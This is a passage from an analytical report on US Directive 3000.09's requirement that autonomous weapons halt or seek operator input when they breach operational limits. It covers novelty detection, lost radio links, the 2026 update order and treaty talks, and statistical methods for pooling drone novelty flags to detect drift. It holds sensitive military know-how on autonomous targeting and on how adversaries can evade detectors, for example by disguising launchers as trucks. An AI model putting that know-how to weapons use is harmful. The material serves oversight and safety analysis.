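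For many autonomous weapons, senior officials must check before formal development that the design includes the ability to terminate an engagement or seek operator input. Their checklist for approval before fielding omits this item but includes realistic test results. Semi-autonomous weapons and some supervised defensive weapons are exempt from this senior review. The requirement still applies to them, but it has to be enforced through the ordinary acquisition process. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for urgent military need, though the requirement stays in force. Scharre points out that the 2012 text had the reviewing officials request a waiver together, while the 2023 text lets any one of them request it.

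### Does the clause call for a novelty detector?

The clause does not specify how to detect a breach, but a weapon can stop in response to one only if something on board, or somebody watching, can detect it. How they detect it depends on the limit. Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it, to attack tanks under the following limits.

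| Limit | What could reveal a breach |
|---|---|
| Attack within 20 minutes | A clock |
| Attack inside a circle of 2 km radius | Satellite or inertial navigation |
| Attack only in daylight | A clock or a light sensor |
| Attack only when visibility is at least 3 km | A visibility sensor, or a monitor on the camera image |
| Attack only types of vehicle the classifier was tested on | A novelty detector, with errors |
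| Attack only tanks that the enemy operates | Intelligence, identification signals or a person |

A timer, a navigation system and a light sensor can enforce the first three limits without checking images for novelty. Even a crude novelty detector could enforce the fourth, since the simple input monitor that Dario and colleagues tested on runway images worked best when conditions were very bad. A novelty detector may be the only automatic check available for the fifth limit, but it can't help with the sixth, because an enemy T-72 and an allied one look alike.

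The clause therefore requires a novelty check only if someone sets a limit that nothing else can monitor. A programme office that stated its limits only in minutes and kilometres could comply with the wording on time and area using equipment that missiles have carried for decades. It would then have to argue that no other constraint was "relevant". That would be hard to argue if the system relied on a classifier known to fail in snow, but the directive leaves that judgement to the Pentagon's own officials.

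Limits on time and area also do not prevent attacks on wrong targets within those limits. They probably would not have saved the British Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003, because the aircraft was flying towards the battery when the crew fired.

Other passages in the 2023 directive give better support for novelty detection:

- Before development, officials must verify that the weapon's design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets". Scharre describes this as an important addition, because much of the concern about autonomous weapons is that they will attack something other than the intended target. A classifier that labels an unfamiliar ambulance a tank is an obvious case.
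- Before fielding, officials must verify that a monitoring regime exists to identify and address changes in the "operational environment, data inputs, and use" that could contribute to failures. This is the closest the directive comes to describing out-of-distribution data. But analysts could meet the requirement by studying recordings after each mission, which would be too late for the object in front of the weapon.
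- The glossary lists "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes of failure, next to jamming and decoys.

The first two passages belong to the senior review, so they don't apply to weapons that skip it. The glossary defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, and it expressly rules out achieving safety by never engaging. A detector that flagged every target would therefore also fall short of the directive's aims.

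Although Directive 3000.09 can't be said to require novelty detection, a weapon that a commander has limited to familiar targets or conditions needs some way to recognise unfamiliar ones. Whether it can comply with the limit depends on how well it does this. In the running example, the strict setting detects 60% of novel objects, so a weapon using it would miss 40% of the breaches of the "tested types only" limit. The sensitive setting would miss 10%. Either figure might count as "sufficient confidence" for some missions and not for others, and the directive gives no way to decide. The Pentagon's 2024 manual on operational testing is more specific, since it at least requires out-of-distribution samples in the independent test set.

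### When the radio link is down

A weapon without a radio link can't obtain operator input, so if it reaches one of its limits, it has to terminate the engagement or wait until contact returns. The choice of fallback, such as diverting or self-destructing over a safe area, is therefore part of complying with the clause.

Losing the communications link does not by itself trigger the clause. An autonomous weapon that is still within its limits can continue to select and attack targets even though nobody can call it back. A commander who wants to prevent this could make a working link one of the operational constraints, but jamming is so common in modern war that the weapon might then rarely complete an attack.

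The 2012 directive had a separate rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. Designers had to make sure that, if communications were degraded or lost, the weapon would engage only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. The 2023 text drops the sentence containing this rule, and Scharre's annotations do not discuss the omission.

The practical effect may be small. Under the 2023 definition, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, whether or not the link works. A weapon designed to start choosing its own targets when the link fails would have an autonomous mode, which the 2023 text excludes from the semi-autonomous exemption from senior review. It might still qualify for one of the exemptions for supervised defensive weapons. But engineers no longer have a plain instruction about this common failure and have to work out what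 is required from definitions and exemptions.

Jamming can also prevent a munition from detecting that it has breached its limits. An enemy who jams the radio may jam satellite navigation too, leaving the munition with only inertial navigation. With the constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared used earlier for the taxiing aircraft, its position error would grow to 450 metres after five minutes and 1.8 km after ten. To be sure of staying inside its 2 km circle, the munition would have to keep its estimated position within 1,550 metres of the centre after five minutes and within 200 metres after ten. The clause covers a weapon that can't keep within its limits but not one that can't determine whether it has, though a cautious reading would apply the same requirement to both.

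It is also unclear how much of the mission must stop when an engagement is terminated. The glossary defines "unintended engagement" but not "engagement", so the requirement could plausibly allow a munition to drop one flagged vehicle and look for another within the same limits. The detector could err on each new object. If the munition passes ten novel civilian vehicles and its detector flags 90% of such vehicles, the chance that it misses at least one is 65%, assuming independent errors. Any unflagged vehicle that the classifier mistakes for a tank could become a target. Requiring the munition to return after, say, two flags would reduce this risk, but more missions would be abandoned.

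### What operators must be able to see and do

If the link works, the usefulness of operator input depends on the weapon's interface. The 2023 directive requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. It adds that an interface can do this by clearly indicating which actions the operator needs to perform and which the system will perform. This addresses the kind of mode confusion that led to the second Patriot shootdown of 2003.

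A novelty flag would be a natural part of status feedback, but the directive doesn't require that an operator see one. A display could show fuel, position, mode and a target labelled "tank" without revealing that the object looked like nothing in the training data. A separate new provision calls for technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain. Scharre links this provision to deep learning, which often produces systems that are hard to explain and which took off in 2012, the year of the first directive.

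The directive also doesn't limit how often a weapon may seek operator input or specify how quickly an operator must be able to answer. A weapon could technically comply while sending its operator more requests than one person can check.

### The 2026 order to update the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which aims to speed up the use of AI in national security. The memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. Searches in early December 2026 found no published update. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have updated the directive without releasing it. The memorandum also called for a classified annex on sensitive issues, so even a published update might not contain every rule.

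The memorandum says that national security agencies must assure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Two of its definitions bear on novel inputs:

- **Robustness** is the ability to "maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances", including outside the intended operating conditions.
- **Controllability** is the ability to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to take corrective action as needed.

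Under the first definition, robustness means continuing to perform outside intended conditions, but the directive requires a weapon to terminate an engagement or seek operator input when it can't stay within its limits. The two are compatible if "a level of performance" can include safely withholding fire, but a contractor who measured performance by targets hit would have a reason to make the weapon stop less often.

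Controllability fits novelty detection better, since flagging an unfamiliar input is a form of monitoring and abstaining is a corrective action. But the definition mentions operation and outcomes, not inputs, and for a weapon the outcome of an error may be a strike on the wrong target.

Agencies must also make sure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A vendor that changed a detector's novelty threshold through a software update without telling the government would arguably break this rule. A fallback response to the detector's flags might also break the rule if an adversary could trigger it on purpose.

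### Concerns in Congress

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rushed update, warning that weakening safeguards or disrupting rigorous reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths (Gallego, 2026). He asked how the Pentagon would stop adversaries from manipulating hastily fielded systems to cause such incidents, which could make the United States lose access to bases in allied countries. Novelty detectors are weakest against such adversaries because they choose inputs that look familiar.

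Gallego had received no reply when NOTUS published *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* later in June. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The 2023 version of the directive does not require this. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and it calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander could exercise before launch.

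The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would have put some of the directive's testing rules into law, NOTUS reported in June. It would also have required the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress, and barred the military from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgement, which it didn't define. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes another provision, meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force. Incident reports could be more useful for assessing novelty detectors than a general rule on judgement, because no armed force appears to have published error rates from operational platforms.

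### Related commitments outside the directive

The directive incorporates the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020. The principle closest to the requirement to terminate an engagement or seek operator input is "governable", under which AI should be able to "detect and avoid unintended consequences" and people should be able to disengage or deactivate systems that "demonstrate unintended behavior". The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding 2023 US initiative that more than 50 states have endorsed, contains a nearly identical commitment.

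The clause applies when a weapon can't keep within its limits, whereas the power to deactivate in these texts applies once a system has misbehaved. A classifier that misidentifies an ambulance as a tank with high confidence may show no misbehaviour until the weapon attacks. The wording on detecting and avoiding consequences is broader, and a novelty detector is one way to act on it in time, but neither text specifies how early detection must happen.

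Britain's rules are in JSP 936, a 2024 Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI. It sets out how defence staff should apply the ministry's ethical principles and makes named senior officials responsible for doing so. One principle requires AI systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. As with the American texts, a project team has to define "robust" as a stated error rate under stated conditions before anyone can test it.

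International law could go further, but the main negotiations on autonomous weapons have moved slowly. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. Their expert group's 2023 report listed limits on target types, duration, area and scale among the measures for keeping such weapons lawful, so the idea behind the American clause already has international support. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reports that 98 states favoured a binding agreement by the middle of the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026.

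The conference did not start treaty negotiations. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, and that states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status remains unsettled. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. The expert group will continue drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the result should be binding, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026). Until then, the requirement to terminate an engagement or seek operator input remains American policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite.

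### Is a general clause enough?

People who think the existing rules are broadly adequate value their flexibility. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that the Pentagon wrote it to adapt to new technology. He was not very worried about the update because the military has its own reasons to want reliable weapons. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for tighter definitions within the present framework. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, expects any policy on AI to be out of date within six months.

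The clause's history partly supports them. The Pentagon wrote the first version four years before Hendrycks and Gimpel published the softmax baseline for novelty detection, yet the clause can still apply to weapons that use neural networks. A rule that named a particular detector would have become outdated. It might also have given false assurance, because detectors often miss unfamiliar vehicles in tests.

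Critics doubt that general wording will restrain a military in a hurry. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, said after the Geneva conference that delaying a binding instrument puts civilians at risk because forces are already using the technology. The privacy group EPIC titled its response to the memorandum *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Even Horowitz wants Congress to write the central role of human judgement into law.

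The critics have the better case on enforcement, because the same department sets a weapon's limits, decides how much confidence is sufficient and judges whether the weapon complies, while outsiders see almost none of the evidence. But a binding treaty that repeated the clause's general wording would leave the technical gap open. Regulators could close much of that gap without prescribing a method by making each programme list every limit on its weapon, the sensor that detects a breach, that sensor's measured miss and false alarm rates, and what the weapon does if the operator doesn't respond. If a limit on target types had no sensor listed, the programme would have to add a novelty check or leave the identification to a person.

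## Pooling flags across a fleet to detect drift

For weapons that go through senior review, Directive 3000.09 requires a way to notice changes in the operating environment and data after fielding. Pooling novelty flags is one way to look for such changes. Accuracy would be a better measure, but someone has to establish what each object really was, and that may never happen for a vehicle seen once over hostile ground. A flag needs no confirmed label and takes only one bit per object, so the surveillance drone can report all 2,000 results from a sortie in 250 bytes, over a link too poor to carry a single image.

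The closest published system, *Nazar* (Hao, Karayanni and colleagues, 2023), runs on phones. Each phone flags any input for which its classifier's maximum softmax probability falls below 0.9, and sends every result to a central log with the device's identity, location, local time and model version. The researchers found single flags too noisy to act on, so the system looks for patterns across the whole log.

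### From flag rate to novel share

If a fraction π of objects is novel, the detection rate is D and the false alarm rate is F, then

flag rate = πD + (1 − π)F

On the drone's sensitive setting, this is 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.7%, or 134 flags per sortie. If an opponent's new equipment raised the novel share to 5%, the flag rate would be 9.25%, or 185 flags. An analyst who knows only the flag rate can turn the formula round:

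π = (flag rate − F) / (D − F)

A flag rate of 9.25% gives an estimated novel share of 0.0425/0.85 = 5%, which is correct if D and F are the same as in testing. But suppose haze raises the false alarm rate from 5% to 7.6% while the true novel share stays at 2%. The flag rate is again 9.25%, so the formula still gives 5%. Each extra percentage point of false alarms adds about 1.15 points to the estimate. If the false alarm rate instead fell to 3%, the estimate would be −0.3%, which at least shows that something is wrong, because a share can't be negative.

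A change in the false alarm rate shifts the estimate far more when the detector is poor, because D − F is then small. In one arrangement of Lee and Kim's radar test, the system detected only 9% of unknown vehicles. With that detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate, a one-percentage-point rise in false alarms would move the estimate by about 25 percentage points.

The table shows how little the flag rate reveals about its own cause.

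| What happened | Novel share | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 90% | 5% | 6.7% |
| More novel objects | 5% | 90% | 5% | 9.25% |
| Haze over familiar objects | 2% | 90% | 7.6% | 9.25% |
| More novel objects, which resemble familiar ones | 5% | 39% | 5% | 6.7% |
| More novel objects, and crews switch to the strict setting | 5% | 60% | 1% | 3.95% |

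### How much one sortie can show

Even with D and F fixed, the flag rate varies by chance. If the 2,000 objects were independent, the number of flags would have a standard deviation of about 11. The rise from 134 to 185 flags is about 4.6 standard deviations, so a single sortie would reveal it.

Objects on one sortie are not independent, because they share the same light, weather, terrain and camera. If any two flags from the same sortie have a correlation of ρ, then n objects carry as much information about the flag rate as

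n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.0095, the drone's 2,000 objects are worth only 100. The standard deviation grows from 11 flags to 50, and the same rise is now only about one standard deviation, which an ordinary sortie could easily produce. Restoring the original 4.6 takes about 20 sorties.

A correlation as small as 0.0095 corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points in the underlying flag rate between sorties, so one flight might average 5% and the next 8%. Changes in weather alone could plausibly cause that much variation. Examining more objects on each flight hardly helps, because the objects from one sortie can never be worth more than 1/ρ, or about 105, independent ones. The 20 sorties must also be independent of each other, because twenty drones over the same valley on the same foggy morning could provide little more information than one.

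### Control charts and cumulative sums

A control chart plots each sortie's flag rate between limits, usually three standard deviations either side of the normal value. The limits should come from the observed spread between normal sorties, which here puts the upper one at 14.2%. Assuming that objects are independent would give limits of 5.0% and 8.4%, and about half of all normal sorties would fall outside them because of the correlation above. With the 14.2% limit, false alarms are rare, about one in 740 sorties if flag rates follow a bell curve, but after the rise to 9.25% it would take 23 sorties on average for one to cross the limit.

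A cumulative sum, which Vanderbilt's monitor used on video frames, detects small lasting changes sooner than a control chart does. Suppose the normal flag rate is 6.7%, the allowance is 1.25 points and the alarm is set at 12.5 points. If the flag rate rises to 9.25%, the sum grows by 1.3 points per sortie on average and reaches the alarm level after about ten sorties. False alarms occur roughly once in 900 sorties. A control chart detects sudden large changes sooner, so the two work well together.

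DataEval's *Monitor shifts in operational data*, a software guide for engineers who test and evaluate models, applies similar limits to image features instead of flags. It divides incoming images into chunks and compares each chunk with limits learned from reference data. In its example, the last 60% of 5,823 photographs have added noise, and all four drift tests detect drift in the last three of five chunks. But the noise was easy to detect, since a classifier could separate noisy images from clean ones almost perfectly.

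### Testing the whole score distribution

A flag records only whether a score passed the threshold, so counting flags is less sensitive to drift than averaging scores. Suppose a clouding lens raises every familiar object's score by a tenth of a standard deviation, and the scores follow a bell curve. Over 2,000 independent objects, the false alarm rate rises from 5% to 6.1%, which is 2.3 times the rate's own standard deviation. The average score rises by 4.5 times its own standard deviation. A drone can send its scores as a short histogram, which takes very little bandwidth.

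Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways of testing whether a batch of new images comes from the same distribution as the old ones. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

Z = max over s of |share of old scores up to s − share of new scores up to s|

Their best method ran this test separately on the probability that an existing classifier gave each class, so any fleet with a classifier on board could use the method without a new network. The threshold for each test was made stricter to allow for the number of classes.

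The method detected shifts less often when only some of the images had changed. Across many kinds of change to two small image datasets, it detected the shift in an average of 64% of tests with 100 images when all of them were altered, but only 25% when a tenth were. With 10,000 images, the detection rates were 86% and 66%. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection may work better when only a small share of images has changed. The drone's rise from 2% to 5% novel objects affects an even smaller share, which is a reason to keep individual flags as well as score distributions.

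False alarms also accumulate when a test is repeated every day. A daily test with a 5% false alarm rate will raise an average of 1.5 false alarms a month, and a fleet that runs 20 such tests will average one a day. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data that had not changed. The population stability index, which compares histograms and is common in industry, raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 records, on 29 days with batches of 100, and on an average of 0.4 days with batches of 250. The usual alarm level for this index is a fixed 0.2, but with ten histogram bins, chance alone produces an average of about 0.18 in a batch of 50.

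The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised false alarms on fewer than one day in 30 at every batch size. Another test, maximum mean discrepancy, raised false alarms just as rarely but detected almost none of the real changes, so a low false alarm count alone is weak evidence that a test works. The detailed results list the same number of false alarms with and without a stricter threshold to allow for multiple tests, which does not support Singh's conclusion that the stricter threshold greatly reduces them.

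### Sequential tests

Sequential tests are designed for checking data repeatedly. The betting martingale described earlier is one, but it reacts slowly after a long period of normal data. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure avoids this by adding up the evidence from every possible starting point of the change. The tradeoff is that it guarantees only a minimum average time before a false alarm.

Both kinds of test can react to harmless changes. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) adapts the p-values to try to prevent this. If night images become twice as common, the system doubles the weight of night images in the calibration set, so a new image no longer looks strange merely because it was taken at night. When new inputs are unlike anything in the calibration set, there is nothing to reweight, and the system raises an alarm.

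WATCH also runs a second monitor, an ordinary martingale on the inputs alone. If both monitors react, the inputs have changed too much for the system to adapt. If only the main monitor reacts, the inputs look the same but the right answers have changed.

In an experiment on medical spending, the researchers introduced a change that did not make the model's prediction intervals any less reliable. A standard martingale raised an alarm, but WATCH did not. When the change was harmful, WATCH detected it after an average of 116 to 190 observations on three datasets, while a method that tracked prediction errors directly, with similar control of false alarms, needed 537 to 803. Standard martingales were about as fast as WATCH, so its advantage over them is that it avoids needless alarms.

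WATCH's main monitor needs a label for every observation, but the chief attraction of flags is that they don't require labels. A fleet without labels could use only the monitor on inputs, which cannot separate harmful changes from harmless ones. Successive video frames would also break the false alarm guarantee, which requires that a new observation not depend on the order of earlier ones, a condition added in a correction to the paper. Treating each sortie as a single observation would fit the theory better but would slow detection.

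### What else moves a fleet's flag rate

**Mission mix.** A fleet's flag rate can rise just because its missions change. Suppose drones flag 4% of objects over desert and 12% over forest. If forest sorties rise from a third of the total to two-thirds, the fleet's flag rate rises from 6.7% to 9.3%, although the rate over each terrain is unchanged. Mine-hunting vehicles face the same problem. Alex Campbell, the Navy lead at the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), told Latent AI, a software vendor, that the bottom of the Red Sea looks different from the bottom off Hawaii. Comparing desert sorties only with other desert sorties removes the effect. But a fleet that has moved to harder terrain may have become less accurate overall, so analysts should keep the combined figure too.

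**Thresholds and software.** Changing from the strict to the sensitive setting triples a fleet's flag rate, from 2.2% to 6.7%. The opposite change is more dangerous because it can hide drift. If crews who are tired of alerts choose the strict setting just as new equipment appears, the flag rate falls to 3.95% even though the novel share more than doubles. Every report should therefore include the threshold and the model version. Updates elsewhere in the system can also set off drift detectors. In *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026), an update to a parking service's software set off all three detectors that were monitoring its processor use.

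If sensor wear, such as a scratched lens, makes one drone in a fleet of 20 flag half of all familiar objects, the fleet's flag rate rises from 6.7% to 8.9%. The median drone's rate would barely change, and comparing each drone with others flying over the same ground would identify the faulty one. A unit error can look similar. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a software module that expects Celsius when the system uses Fahrenheit.

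Drones that meet an opponent's new air defences are the least likely to come back, and their loss can hide drift from the pooled flag rate. Suppose 4 of 20 drones fly over an area where 10% of objects are novel, while the rest see the usual 2%. The fleet's flag rate should be 8.1%, but if the four are shot down before they report, it is 6.7%, the normal rate. Sending running totals during the flight would save some of this evidence. Analysts should also treat missing reports as a warning, especially when they cluster in one area, rather than just averaging the reports that arrive.

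**Selective reporting.** To save bandwidth, a platform might send only its flagged objects, but computing a flag rate also requires the number of objects examined. Partial reports distort the rate too. If all 134 flags arrive but a bad link loses half of the unflagged results, the apparent flag rate is 12.6%. Sending a running count of all objects examined takes a few bytes and prevents both problems.

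Nazar searches for such causes by checking which conditions are associated with flags. In a small illustration, both inputs from snowy weather are flagged, compared with one of three from clear weather, so a flag is three times as likely in snow. The system can only find causes that are recorded in the log. Hao and colleagues point out that if one manufacturer's lenses were faulty and the log did not list lens makers, the system might attribute the flags to the phone model or the city.

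Its default settings are also better suited to detecting changes in weather than new weapons. A condition counts as a cause only if at least 51% of the inputs recorded under it are flagged. Snow might meet that threshold, but a valley where new launchers have raised the drone's flag rate from 6.7% to 9.25% would not.

### Drift without flags, and flags without harm

A perfectly run fleet monitor can still miss a serious change. If the extra 3% of novel objects look so ordinary that the detector flags only 5% of them, the same share as for familiar objects, the flag rate stays at 6.7%. Pooling more sorties cannot help, because the flag rate has not changed. An opponent who disguises launchers as trucks is aiming for this result. Rabanser and colleagues say that their tests do not defend against worst-case attacks.

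The meaning of an object can also change while its appearance stays the same. If an army starts to use a common civilian lorry to carry rockets, images of that lorry will still resemble the training data, so no image-based detector will flag them. Only confirmed labels or other intelligence would reveal the change.

The opposite mismatch, many flags but high accuracy, is also common. Rainey and colleagues found it with clean simulated radar images. They point out that commercial drift monitors are even less closely tied to performance, because they compare new data with the training data without using the model. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues' tests detected that new photographs of household objects showed them from the other side, but the classifier was as accurate as before.

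Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose a monitor that should react only to harmful changes. It works in three steps:

1. Train the classifier so that its last layer represents many plausible versions of itself, all of which fit the training data.
2. Draw many batches of familiar inputs. For each batch, record how often the most dissenting version disagrees with the classifier's answers.
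3. In the field, compute the same figure for each new batch, and raise an alarm if it is higher than, say, 95% of the familiar ones.

If every plausible version gives the same answers on the new data, the training data probably determines those answers, however strange the images look. The method needs neither labels nor stored training data during operation, which would suit a drone that an enemy might capture, and it produces only one number per batch to transmit. Its guarantees depend on assumptions about the kind of change. Because all the versions share the same internal features, they could all give the same wrong answer. The method also could not detect that the lorry has started to carry rockets.

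### Project AMMO

The US Navy's Project AMMO, the best-documented military programme for monitoring fielded recognition models, covers uncrewed underwater vehicles that look for mines. According to Verdict (2024), the Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit began working together in 2022 because the models were inaccurate and slow to adapt to enemy attacks and new surroundings. Five companies supplied parts of the system (Verdict, 2024).

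Fiddler AI's *U.S. Navy PMS 408 Reduces ML Model Update Time by 97%*, a vendor's case study, gives the most detail about what the project monitored. Developers examined maps of the model's image features to find changes in its behaviour, received alerts about inconsistencies in image data, and could track how sensor data differed from the training data. DIU's *Arize Ai — AMMO* says that another company's tools group similar images so that developers can identify new targets faster. The pipeline also had to bring data back from the vehicles, retrain the models and prepare them for the vehicles' hardware.

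This is drift monitoring, but none of these accounts mentions pooled novelty flags or reports how often the alerts were right. The companies' publicised results are about speed. In the Reuters report *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (Stone, 2026), Domino Data Lab says it has cut the time to update a model for new mines from as much as six months to days. A Navy spokesman was not immediately able to comment.

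Faster updates are useful if somebody has noticed that the model is failing, but they don't show that the monitoring detects failures in time. The Navy evidently sees promise in the system. *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (Axios, April 2025) reported that the system's scope was growing beyond mines, and a year later the Navy awarded Domino a contract worth up to $99.7 million, according to Stone. Fiddler AI says the prototype went into production with the Naval Information Warfare Center Pacific. Rainey works at the same centre, so the Navy has in-house evidence that unfamiliar data and poor accuracy are different things.

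### What should follow an alarm

A drift alarm is a reason to investigate, and DataEval goes too far when it says that a model should be retrained once a test detects drift. Analysts should start with the explanations they can check within minutes: whether a threshold or software version has changed, whether reports are missing, and whether the flags come from one drone, one place or one kind of weather.

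If the rise remains after those checks, people need to look at images. Rabanser and colleagues train a classifier to tell new data from old, then have someone label the images it most confidently identifies as new. If the original model is often wrong on those images, the change is probably harmful. In their experiments, this took 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than there were images. Because the selected images are the least typical, the model's error rate on them is a poor guide to its average accuracy. To estimate average accuracy, analysts need to label a random sample that includes unflagged objects. If true accuracy is around 90%, 100 labels are enough to estimate it to within about 6 percentage points, and 400 to within about 3.

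The fleet keeps flying while this goes on, so commanders need an interim measure. They could require a person to confirm every target label in the affected area, or withdraw the model from that task. Hodge and colleagues want developers to write a plan before deployment that sets out what to do immediately, how to assess the alert's impact and how to fix the problem.

The right fix depends on the cause. A worn lens needs replacing, a new type of vehicle needs labelled images, and haze that doesn't reduce accuracy may need only a new reference set and threshold. Retraining on all the flagged images together can do harm. Hao and colleagues adapted an image classifier to 16 kinds of corruption. Separate versions for each condition raised average accuracy from 39% to 62%, while one version adapted to all conditions reached only 42%. The version adapted to fog scored 67% in fog but 27% on clear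 images, where the version for clear images scored 75%, so a drone that kept using the fog version in clear weather would have been less accurate. Those adaptations used no labels, which would be risky where an opponent can influence what the drones see.

After any fix, engineers have to measure the normal flag rate again before they restart the charts. A retrained classifier has different features, so its novelty scores differ too. Comparing them with the old baseline could set off another alarm on the first day.
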